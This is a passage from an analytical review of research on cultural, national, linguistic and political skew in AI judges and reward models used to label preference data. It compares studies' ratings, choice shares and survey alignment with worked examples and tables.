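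The clearest gap in how well AI judges match different raters concerns race, while the survey studies drew attention mostly to politics, education, income, age and religion. The survey evidence is strongest for politics, but there is no comparable evidence from ratings. POPQUORN records its annotators' gender, race, age, occupation and education but not their politics. The older Measuring Hate Speech corpus, one of five datasets used by Alipour and colleagues, might help. They list ideology among the traits that another team used with the corpus, though they analyzed only gender and ethnicity themselves. Comparing judges' ratings with those of the corpus's liberal and conservative annotators would be an easy first test.

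None of these rating studies also gave its judges an opinion survey, so even a match in every row of the table would show only a tendency that models share, not that a model's survey answers predict bias in its labels.

Most of these studies also had judges rate single texts, and a gap in ratings may not produce a gap in choices. Suppose White annotators give two replies average offensiveness ratings of 2.0 and 3.0, Black annotators give them 2.5 and 3.5, and a judge gives them 2.0 and 3.0. The judge's ratings match White annotators' exactly and are half a point below Black annotators'. But if the task is to choose the less offensive reply, the judge and both groups pick the first. Some of the measured race gap probably wouldn't change choices either, because Black annotators gave higher ratings on average.

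A judge can also choose a different reply from a group even when its ratings are close to theirs. Suppose White annotators rate the replies 2.4 and 2.6, Black annotators rate them 2.6 and 2.4, and the judge again agrees with White annotators. Its ratings are only 0.2 points away from those of Black annotators, but it chooses the reply they consider more offensive.

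## Do AI judges favour some countries' views and customs?

Testing whether a judge leans towards one country requires ratings of the same material by people from at least two countries. Lee, Sharma and colleagues collected such ratings from Americans and mainland Chinese for *Jury Duty* (2026). Other studies lack such ratings, so they compare a model's choices with another standard, such as picking every culture equally often.

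### American and Chinese ratings of the same images

The *Jury Duty* benchmark contains 626 computer-generated images of food, fashion and architecture. They are in pairs that show an American and a Chinese version of the same subject, such as a celebratory meal, and each pair has a question to be answered with a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers looked for subjects on which American and Chinese tastes differ. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many Chinese people see it as fresh and reliable.

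Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the images. Within each group they mostly agreed, but the two groups' mean ratings of an image differed by 1.77 points on average, with a correlation of −0.12. Six models then rated the same images, three American (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three Chinese (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). Each model used ten prompts. Two were neutral, four told it to answer as an American and four as a Chinese person. The table shows how far the models' ratings were from each group's, averaged over models and prompts.

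| Images | Distance from American annotators | Distance from Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The judges were somewhat closer to the American annotators on American images and much closer to the Chinese annotators on Chinese images. Overall, they were closer to the Chinese annotators, contrary to what the survey results would suggest.

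Much of this lean arises because the judges rarely gave low ratings. Only 6–16% of each model's ratings were 1 or 2. On the 213 images that Americans rated 2 or lower on average, the models gave ratings that low only 10–24% of the time. If Americans rate a convenience-store meal 2 and Chinese annotators rate it 4, a judge that gives every image a 4 matches the Chinese annotators and is two points away from the Americans, even though it doesn't distinguish between foods. If the benchmark had contained more American dishes that Chinese annotators dislike, the same judge would have seemed to favour American tastes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the lean depends on which images they chose.

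They argue that some of the lean is real, because it persisted when the prompt told the judge to answer as an American. They placed the ratings of Chinese images on a scale from −1 (the Chinese average) to 1 (the American average). The models scored −0.35 over all prompts and −0.20 with the American prompts, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint. But even the most effective American prompt raised the share of low ratings on the images Americans disliked to only 22–27%, so the shortage of low ratings could also explain the remaining lean.

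The correlations are better evidence, because they don't depend on how high or how spread out a judge's ratings are. Every model's ratings correlated more strongly with the Chinese annotators' ratings than with the Americans', even though the Chinese annotators agreed less among themselves, which usually weakens a correlation.

A preference label, however, depends on which of two options the judge rates higher. On average, the models rated American images 0.16 points above Chinese ones. American annotators rated them 2.20 points higher, and Chinese annotators 0.85 points lower. If the models had chosen between the two images in each pair, they would probably have picked the American one slightly more often, and so agreed slightly more often with the American annotators. A model's ratings can therefore be closer to the Chinese annotators' ratings and still produce choices that slightly favour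 the United States.

The lean also changed when the researchers used real photographs, although they had only 30 pairs. The judges still leaned towards the Chinese annotators on Chinese photographs, by 0.18, but they leaned towards the Americans on American photographs by 0.39. Averaging the two gives a slight American lean.

The country where a model was developed made little difference. On Chinese images, the American models' ratings were 1.00 point from the Chinese annotators' ratings and 1.74 from the American annotators'. For the Chinese models, the distances were 0.88 and 1.92. Showing the judges five images with one group's ratings did not bring their own ratings closer to that group's in particular. Whichever group's ratings they saw, their ratings of Chinese images moved slightly closer to the Chinese annotators', mainly because they gave more 5s.

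The human ratings used for comparison also come from a narrow group. All ten annotators were between 24 and 30, were recruited through university social media groups and knew both cultures well. Their ratings can't represent two national populations the way survey samples can.

### Choosing among equally good customs

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) covered more cultures but used no human ratings. Its twelve cultures include regions such as Assam and Northern Nigeria. The benchmark has 304 questions about food, family and leisure, each with four options that come from different cultures and are meant to be equally good answers. An invented example is a question about what to serve at a child's birthday party, with a typical dish from each of the UK, China, Greece and Ethiopia as the options.

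Six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, chose one option for each question, with the options in four different orders. Because some cultures appeared more often than others, the researchers adjusted for this when calculating each culture's share of the choices. If a model chose culture $c$ in $n_c$ of the $a_c$ cases where it was an option, its share is

$$s_c=\frac{n_c/a_c}{\sum_k n_k/a_k}$$

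where the sum runs over all twelve cultures. A model with no preference would give each culture a share of 1/12, or 0.083. The table shows the average shares for eight of the cultures. The last column converts them into the approximate percentage of times that models chose a culture's option when it was available, which would be 25% without any preference.

| Culture | Share of choices | Chosen when available (approximate) |
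|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.182 | 55% |
| US | 0.170 | 51% |
| China | 0.098 | 29% |
| South Korea | 0.097 | 29% |
| Spain | 0.091 | 27% |
| Greece | 0.071 | 21% |
| Ethiopia | 0.030 | 9% |
| Northern Nigeria | 0.030 | 9% |

All six models favoured the UK and the US. Choices were most uneven for DeepSeek V3.2, from a Chinese company, and least uneven for Google's small Gemma 3n.

This task is partly like a survey and partly like a judgment. The model picks a short lettered option, and none is supposed to be better than the others, as in a survey. But the options are possible answers to a practical question rather than opinions, as in a judgment. The shares don't measure label skew, because no one asked people in the twelve cultures which answers they preferred, and some Ethiopians, for example, might also choose the British party food.

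Equal shares may not be the right standard either, because all the questions were in English and a model might reasonably guess that someone who writes in English lives in the UK or the US. Telling the models where the user lives helped, but they still chose the local option only 43–57% of the time, which suggests that this guess isn't the whole explanation. The share rose to 50–66% when the prompt added that the user wanted something locally appropriate. For users in Northern Nigeria, the models still chose another culture's option 59% of the time. The instructions widened the gap between the most and least chosen cultures in every model, because they worked best for cultures that the models already chose often.

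A model that picks the wrong food for a Nigerian user may favour British food, or it may be unable to identify the Nigerian option. AI judges can therefore appear to have national preferences for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

### Preference for a language

Suppose a judge compares an English reply and a Swahili reply to the parent whose son refuses to go to church. If it picks the English one regardless of their advice, its labels will look skewed towards English-speaking countries. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested for this kind of preference using factual questions, so opinions could hardly affect the result.

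*Fairness or Fluency?* used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3-70B, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with instructions to ignore the language of the answers. In one experiment, one answer was in English and the other in another language. The study measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the other answer was correct. If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, the difference is 20 percentage points. That judge chooses the English answer 85% of the time when it is correct and 35% of the time when it is incorrect, or 60% overall.

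When the question was in English, the judges usually preferred the English answer. When it was in the other language, the preference depended on the judge. Aya-Expanse-32B, a model built for multilingual use, almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model trained specifically for judging, almost always favored the other language. So no single correction for language would work for every judge.

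Judges' preference for predictable text explains part of this. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between how much more surprising an answer was and how much the judge preferred it was about −0.3 to −0.4. Including the answers' languages improved the prediction of the judge's preferences further, especially for Yoruba. But the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in the judge's own style before measuring how predictable they were. They note that this may have added noise, which would make the separate effect of language look larger than it is.

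Reward models have similar problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, translated replies about cultural customs into ten languages and left the original question unchanged. A consistent reward model would give every translation nearly the same score. They measured consistency as $e^{-k|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the score of a translation and the score of the reply in the question's own language. This measure is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by the constant $k$.

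Consistency varied widely between reward models and between languages. Better reward models were generally more consistent, but even they were inconsistent in some languages. The best one was relatively consistent when the question was in Chinese, while the next two favored English.

In RLAIF, both responses usually come from the same model answering the same prompt, so they will mostly be in the same language. When they are, a judge's preference for English over Swahili can't affect the label. But judges are also less accurate in some languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* found that when both answers were in the same language, judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. A less accurate judge gives noisier labels, which agree less often with speakers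 of that language even if the judge shares their views.

Prompt language is unlikely to explain the results in *Jury Duty*. The judges rated the images with both English and Chinese prompts, and changing the language barely affected how well their ratings correlated with either group's.

### Lack of knowledge about a culture

Suppose a judge compares a correct and an incorrect description of a custom. It can identify the correct one for 90% of American customs and 60% of Thai customs, and guesses on the rest. It will choose correctly 95% of the time for American customs and 80% of the time for Thai ones. If Americans and Thais all know their own customs, the judge's choices will match Americans' answers 15 percentage points more often than Thais'. This gap comes from missing information about Thai customs, and supplying that information would remove it, but it looks just like label skew towards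 the United States.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that tests this kind of knowledge. It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language. The reward model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Strong language models wrote the correct responses using reference material about the right culture, and various models wrote the wrong ones using material about a different culture. Three people checked 200 sets of responses per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time. A response counts as correct if it fits the reference material, whether or not people in that culture prefer it.

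Seven of the top ten judges were ordinary chat models, and the other three were reward models trained to output only a score. The table shows the accuracy of one model of each kind in four of the ten languages.

| Judge | English | German | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average over ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (chat model) | 71.5% | 83.4% | 78.4% | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (score only) | 77.5% | 75.3% | 64.3% | 66.9% | 71.0% |

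Comparing one judge's scores across languages is risky because the questions differ between cultures and some sets may be harder than others. Comparing two judges on the same questions avoids this problem. INF-ORM beat Qwen3 by 6 points in English and lost to it by 14 in Vietnamese. A developer who replaced Qwen3 with INF-ORM would get labels that fit American customs better and Vietnamese customs worse, even if neither model preferred either country's way of life.

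Across all the reward models, safety questions were the easiest and questions about values the hardest. Performance on the values questions also varied most between cultures. These questions came from the World Values Survey, but the reward models chose the response that best matched a given culture instead of answering the survey themselves. A model that would give very liberal answers to the survey itself could still do well by recognizing which response fits a conservative country.

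To see what the scores depended on, the researchers edited 300 responses about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. They changed either the key cultural fact or something superficial, such as the wording, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so a response could score well merely for naming a culture.

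These gaps in knowledge matter for training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the resulting chatbots' scores on separate tests of cultural knowledge and relevance. Accuracy on an older multilingual benchmark, translated from English, explained less than 10%.

Lack of knowledge might also explain the preference for British and American options in *DiSCo*. Arora and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding a one-line fact about the relevant culture to each option. Each culture's share changed by less than two percentage points on average, even for the model that changed most, and they conclude that the preference is deeply ingrained. But the prompts didn't say where the user lived, so the fact that a dish is popular in Northern Nigeria gave the model no reason to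 choose it. A better test would provide both the facts and the user's location. If the models then chose the Nigerian option for Nigerian users, their earlier errors were probably due to lack of knowledge.

### Reaction to a named country

A judge may also react to a country named in the text or given as the author's home. The evidence on the first case comes from *Poli-Bias*, in which seven models analyzed fictional violations of international law. Each scenario had two versions with the countries' roles reversed, such as Russia attacking Ukraine and Ukraine attacking Russia. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how unevenly a model had treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15.

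To check whether the countries' names affected Claude's own scores, the researchers hid the names in 1,050 pairs of responses. The scores with and without names had an agreement of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Scoring a smaller set of pairs twice with the names visible gave 0.99, so hiding the names made little difference. It lowered the scores for real countries in conflict or tension by 0.20 points more than those for fictional countries. That is small compared with these real countries' average score of about 4 points, but not entirely negligible compared with their average lead of 1.1 points over the comparison group of fictional and uncontested countries.

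However, Claude did not have to choose the better response, so country names might still affect preference labels. The countries had a larger effect on what the other models wrote. Swapping two countries in conflict or tension raised the unevenness score by 1.24 points more than rewording the prompt's opening sentence did. In preference data, some of the difference between responses about Russia and responses about Ukraine may therefore exist before a judge sees them.

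Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect when they changed the supposed author. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine, then rated how much they agreed with each statement. The prompt either gave no author or attributed the statement to a language model, "a person", or a person from China, France or the United States.

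When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall drop was 6.2 percentage points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. For statements about international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek and 14.2 for Grok 2, but only 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

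Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but DeepSeek's answers look less like a general dislike of Chinese authors than an expectation about what a Chinese person should say on a given topic. DeepSeek agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when its author was "a person", and 0% when the author was a person from China. It wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The attribution therefore moved DeepSeek closer to the official Chinese position. On the war in Gaza, it agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people (by 1.2 points) and slightly less with those attributed to Americans (by 1.5).

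Preference data rarely gives the nationality of a response's author, so this effect would seldom arise directly. But a user may mention where they live, and a judge might then favor the reply it predicts someone from that country would want, much as models changed their survey answers for a conservative Republican. Neither study tested this.

### Comparison with the survey results

In GlobalOpinionQA and on Tao and colleagues' cultural map, models' answers were mostly closest to those of people in Western countries. The top of *DiSCo*'s ranking fits this pattern, with the UK and the US far ahead of the rest. The low shares for Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria also fit the finding that models' survey answers tend to be further from those of people in developing countries. But the models chose Chinese and South Korean options more often than Greek ones, which a survey score based on closeness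 to Western values would not predict. The amount of training text about each country could explain this ranking at least as well as opinions could.

In *Jury Duty*, the judges' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese annotators, but the judges agreed slightly more with the American annotators about which images to rate higher, so the paper doesn't settle the question. The cultural benchmark for reward models measures how well judges recognize a culture's customs and values, not whose preferences they share.

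None of these studies also gave its judges an opinion survey. Surveys of other models are not a substitute, because even models from the same developer can differ. For instance, Liu, Kaneko and Chu surveyed DeepSeek-R1, while *DiSCo* tested DeepSeek V3.2. Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring both skews in the same models by having five models answer GlobalOpinionQA questions and choose between individualist and collectivist cover letters. But they had no data on which letters people in different countries would prefer, so they could not measure national label skew.

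## What do reward models show when they are given the same surveys?

Researchers can give a reward model an opinion survey and also use it for something close to a judge's work. For the survey, they can give it a question such as "Should parents make teenagers attend religious services?", have it score "yes" and "no" as responses, and see which scores higher. The same model can then score the two replies to the parent whose son won't go to church. Both tests use the model's scores, and it can't withhold a score in either one.

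In RLAIF, reward models learn from AI preference labels, so if GPT-4's labels are skewed, a reward model trained on them should pick up some of that skew. But developers build reward models from language models, so skew in the scores could also come from the underlying language model.

### Seven reward models take an opinion poll

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, surveyed seven open reward models with 493 questions from OpinionQA. The prompt gave the question and the full list of options, followed by one option as the answer, and the model scored each option in turn. Elle turned the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If option $c$ has the score $r_c$, its probability is

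$$P(c)=\frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the formula that links scores to labels when a reward model is trained. Elle then compared the probabilities with the answers of 60 American groups, using OpinionQA's alignment score, and ranked the groups by how well each model matched them. A second comparison used PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

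The seven models ranked the OpinionQA groups similarly, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. A Friedman test, which checks whether some groups rank consistently higher than others, gave p < 0.001. The paper reports the same test statistic, 295.7, for PRISM, which has different groups and questions, so one of the two is probably a copying error. According to Elle, the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also closely matched people with incomes under $30,000 and those who chose "other" as their political party. They matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less closely.

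However, the models agreed much less on region and education, the traits in the headline result, than on some others. The correlation between their rankings was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.45 for regions and 0.42 for education levels. A preference for Southerners and less educated people therefore describes the average of the seven models better than it describes each model. On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits were lower, from 0.08 to 0.66.

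Elle also tried to steer the models towards a group by adding a line to the prompt. The effect size was 0.064 when the line was an answer to an earlier survey question about the trait, 0.086 when it was a short self-description, and 0.148 when it was an instruction to answer as a member of the group. An effect size of 0.1 is conventionally considered small. Most models matched a group better without the extra line. Similarly, profiles did not help tuned judges on average.

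Elle doesn't report who labeled each model's training data, but other papers give some of this information. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, list GPT-4 as the labeler of Nectar, the preference data used to train Starling, and of UltraFeedback, which comes from UltraRM's developers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, count UltraRM among the models trained on human preferences. Both descriptions could be right if UltraRM was trained on both kinds of data. The last column of the table shows how closely each model's answers matched those of all PRISM respondents together.

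| Reward model | Who labeled the training pairs | Alignment with PRISM respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Starling (7B) | GPT-4 | 0.893 |
| UltraRM (13B) | GPT-4, at least in part | 0.887 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia (6.9B) | Probably people | 0.930 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Probably people | 0.853 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia (1.4B) | Probably people | 0.833 |
| Beaver (7B) | Probably people | 0.732 |
| PairRM | Unclear | 0.809 |

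The two reward models trained on AI labels don't stand out, but two are too few to show whether AI labels make a difference, and the models also differ in size and underlying language model. Elle also didn't survey GPT-4, which labeled Starling's data, so the study can't show whether Starling's answers follow GPT-4's.

The results are also old. Elle ran the models between March and November 2024, and most of them date from 2023.

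### Real opinions or an effect of scale?

These results are nearly the opposite of the best-known finding about chatbots, which is that OpenAI's tuned models gave survey answers closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. Elle's reward models look more like base models, whose answers in Santurkar and colleagues' data were closest to those of people with low incomes and little education.

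The difference could be real, perhaps because the people who label preference data have different opinions from the people who write a chatbot's example answers. The reward models may also still reflect opinions found in the base models they were built from. But the difference could instead come from how the study turned scores into probabilities.

Suppose one reward model gives four ordered options scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21. A second reward model has the same preferences on a scale ten times as large, so its scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and its probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The table compares both with a divided group, whose shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and a united group, whose shares are 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03.

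| Reward model | Alignment with the divided group | Alignment with the united group |
|---|---|---|
| Small scores | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Large scores | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The two reward models would choose the same option in every comparison, but on the survey one looks like the divided group and the other like the united group.

Training gives the scale some meaning for full replies like those in the training data, where a difference of 0.85 between two replies corresponds to a 70% preference. A phrase such as "a fair amount" is very different from those replies, and the model's scores for four such phrases may be close together only because none is much of a reply.

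If so, the answers would be flat and would seem to match the most divided groups, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for language models. Elle's models did match people on low incomes, one of those groups, better than they matched people at the political extremes. The absolute scores fit this explanation too. Elle suggests that more capable reward models might match people better. However, the larger Pythia model aligned best with PRISM respondents, even though UltraRM and Starling did better on a test with correct answers.

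The agreement between the models is harder to explain. If their scales differed as much as in the example, some would have ranked the groups in nearly the reverse order. Either most of the seven gave fairly flat answers, or the rankings reflect something other than flatness. Flatness seems the more likely explanation for much of the result, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested language models, not reward models. This could be checked directly by multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant and seeing whether the groups keep their order. Elle's robustness checks varied the prompt format on a single question and found no significant difference.

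Elle also tested the models on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes, and the results are another reason to be cautious about scores for very short answers. Each question has three possible answers: a stereotyped one, a non-stereotyped one and "unknown". Beaver never preferred "unknown". On the questions where one of the other two answers was correct, it preferred the correct one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing between the two. If a model can't pick out the right answer when the text states it, its scores for survey options probably mean little.

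The seven models also differed in their preferences about stereotypes, despite their similar survey rankings. On StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant sentence, UltraRM and PairRM preferred the stereotyped one. Beaver and two of the OpenAssistant models had no clear preference, even against the irrelevant sentence, though for these weaker models that may just reflect poor comprehension.

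### Scoring left-wing and right-wing statements

Fulay and colleagues tested political lean more directly. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in a pair on the same topic, and told it to keep the two similar in style and length. These are close to stance-matched pairs, except that they are statements and not replies to a user. Three reward models trained on preference data scored every statement. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the lean was larger in the larger models, though the models also differed in training data.

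The largest of the three was UltraRM-13B, which is also one of Elle's seven models. Elle mentions no liberal lean in the survey results, but UltraRM leaned left more than the other two on the paired statements. The same model could produce both results. If it scored the left-leaning option 0.1 higher whenever a question had one, softmax would turn that into 52.5% against 47.5%, which looks like almost no opinion in a survey. But the left-leaning option would have the higher score in every direct comparison. An alignment score that compares whole distributions can easily miss a small but consistent preference.

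The researchers then tested whether training for truth alone would produce a political lean. Using no preference data, they trained reward models from three sizes of the base model Pythia on four datasets of true and false statements, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. The reward models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the lean usually grew with model size.

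Political content in the training data doesn't explain this lean. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Style doesn't seem to explain most of it either. They trained a very simple model that uses only three-word sequences, so it can pick up habits of wording but hardly any meaning. It showed a similar lean on only one dataset, the facts that language models had written. They couldn't rule out that Pythia had already learned to associate some political positions with truth. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in a more factual way.

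The lean varied by topic. For each topic, the table shows the average difference in score between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, calculated by adding the topic's coefficient in Fulay and colleagues' regression to the general coefficient. Negative numbers mean that the left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

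| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

On climate change, some left-leaning statements are probably closer to the scientific evidence, so a model that rewards truth should prefer them. This is a less convincing explanation for the left lean on labor unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. On taxes, both kinds of reward model favored the right, so predicting their labels on tax questions from an overall left-leaning survey score would give the wrong direction.

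Telling an AI judge to choose the more truthful response could make its labels lean left on some topics, even if the developer thinks the instruction is politically neutral. This would happen if AI judges associate truth with left-leaning positions, as these reward models did. Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so this remains a guess.

### What reward models inherit

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, so they didn't have to choose a few answer options in advance. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had put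 this question to two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists have sorted into two kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "friends" and "love". On 27 questions about the best thing, Llama's reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma's did, and Gemma's ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 other questions about the worst thing, as it should if the models were responding to meaning. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency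 words for the Gemma group, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama group.

The researchers found the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built from. Llama gave agency words relatively higher probabilities as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma did the same for communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the base models.

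They also compared the language models with a measure that comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. When a developer trains a model $\pi_1$ to earn reward without moving too far from where it began, the ideal result is a model $\pi_2$ with

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. One can turn this around. Given any two models, the logarithm of $\pi_2/\pi_1$ shows which replies a reward model would have to favor to change the first into the second. Rare tokens cause trouble, because a token with a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a million in the other gets a huge ratio, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If "Love" has a probability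 of 0.6 in Gemma and 0.3 in Llama, its weighted value is 0.45 × ln 0.5, or −0.31, while the rare token's is practically zero.

In a comparison of actual Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had the highest value of any token for the change from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had almost the lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

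The formula also shows that two reward models with the same preference rankings can produce very different chatbots, although Elle argues that they will produce the same one. If the original model is equally likely to give either of two replies and $\beta$ is 1, a score difference of 0.85 makes the chatbot 70% likely to give the higher-scoring reply. A difference of 8.5 leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the chatbot almost certain to give that reply.

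### Can preference data remove the inheritance?

The difference between existing reward models could have come from their developers' methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. During training, the Gemma reward model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama model's rose for communion words such as "families".

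The researchers repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap with the other two families remained after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models by other developers still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

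This is a small piece of evidence for carry-over. The replies a language model was likely to give predicted which replies a reward model built from it would score highly, even after training on thousands of people's preferences. But the replies were single words naming the best and worst things in the world, which are very different from opinions on policy or religion. The study also covered only two or three families of models, so it can show that a difference persists but not how well one measurement predicts the other across many models.

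It also makes any survey of reward models harder to interpret. Suppose GPT-4 labels 50,000 pairs and a developer uses them to train one reward model on Llama and another on Gemma. Both are trained on labels with the same skew, but they may still have different values. A lean in Starling's scores could come from GPT-4's labels, from the language model Starling was built on, or from both, and Elle's study cannot separate them.

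### From the reward model to the chatbot

A chatbot might express different opinions after training if its reward model has learned a skew in a judge's labels. Ryan and colleagues looked for such a change by surveying models before and after training. They chose four chatbots built on the open base models Llama 2 or Mistral. Llama 2 Chat was trained on human feedback, while Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling were trained on feedback from GPT-4. The survey consisted of 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven countries of interest had answered.

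The table shows how much closer Llama's answers were to Americans' answers than to answers from three other countries, in percentage points of similarity.

| Country | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots moved in the same direction, and none of the four changed significantly relative to Germany or Australia. Every model was closer to Nigeria than to the United States before training, and closer to the United States afterwards. The initial closeness to Nigeria may be another effect of flat answers, since the models were still base models at that point.

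The three chatbots that learned from GPT-4's labels shifted toward American opinions, but the labels may not be the cause. Llama 2 Chat, which learned from human labels, shifted too. Developers also train a chatbot on example conversations before they use any preferences, and for Tülu and Starling these included text written by OpenAI's models. A chatbot can pick up American opinions by imitating such text, even if the labels aren't skewed.

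Ryan and colleagues also studied the Starling reward model and the chatbot trained with it. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. They ranked the countries by the reward model's scores, reversing the order for questions about something bad. The United States ranked above 99.4% of the other countries. Among the countries in Gallup's polls of Americans, the reward model's ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in 2017 and at 0.85 with those in 2023.

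This high correlation doesn't establish that the labels skew towards the United States. The reward model placed Britain, Canada, Japan and France at the top of Gallup's list and North Korea at the bottom, and people in many other countries might well do the same. Showing a skew would require polls from other countries, preferably ones where people disagree with Americans about the ranking.

The Starling chatbot did not adopt the reward model's ranking of countries. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by how predictable each answer was to the chatbot, and this ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's but closely with those of the other models built on Mistral. They conclude that the training prompts rarely involved opinions about countries, so the reward model had little opportunity to change the chatbot's. Predictability also depends partly on how often a country's name appears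 in ordinary text, which could hide a modest change in preference.

If their explanation is right, skewed labels change a chatbot's opinions mainly on the topics its training prompts cover. A reward model could always score the permissive reply to the parent higher, but a chatbot trained only on prompts about recipes and programming would learn little from this.

These models are from 2023, but newer work also finds that the base model matters. According to Christian and colleagues, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tracked how language models' trade-offs between values changed during training on human feedback. Differences between base models were largest at the start and shrank but did not disappear, as in the reward-model experiments.

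### Changing the principles

A developer can also change the labels by giving the judge different principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with a constitution written by members of the public. They asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants fell into two clusters of opinion. To find rules that both clusters supported, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of each cluster that agreed:

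$$GAC(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

where $s$ is a statement and $g$ is a cluster. The cut-off came to 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one cluster and 80% in the other, which scores 0.72, would just have missed it.

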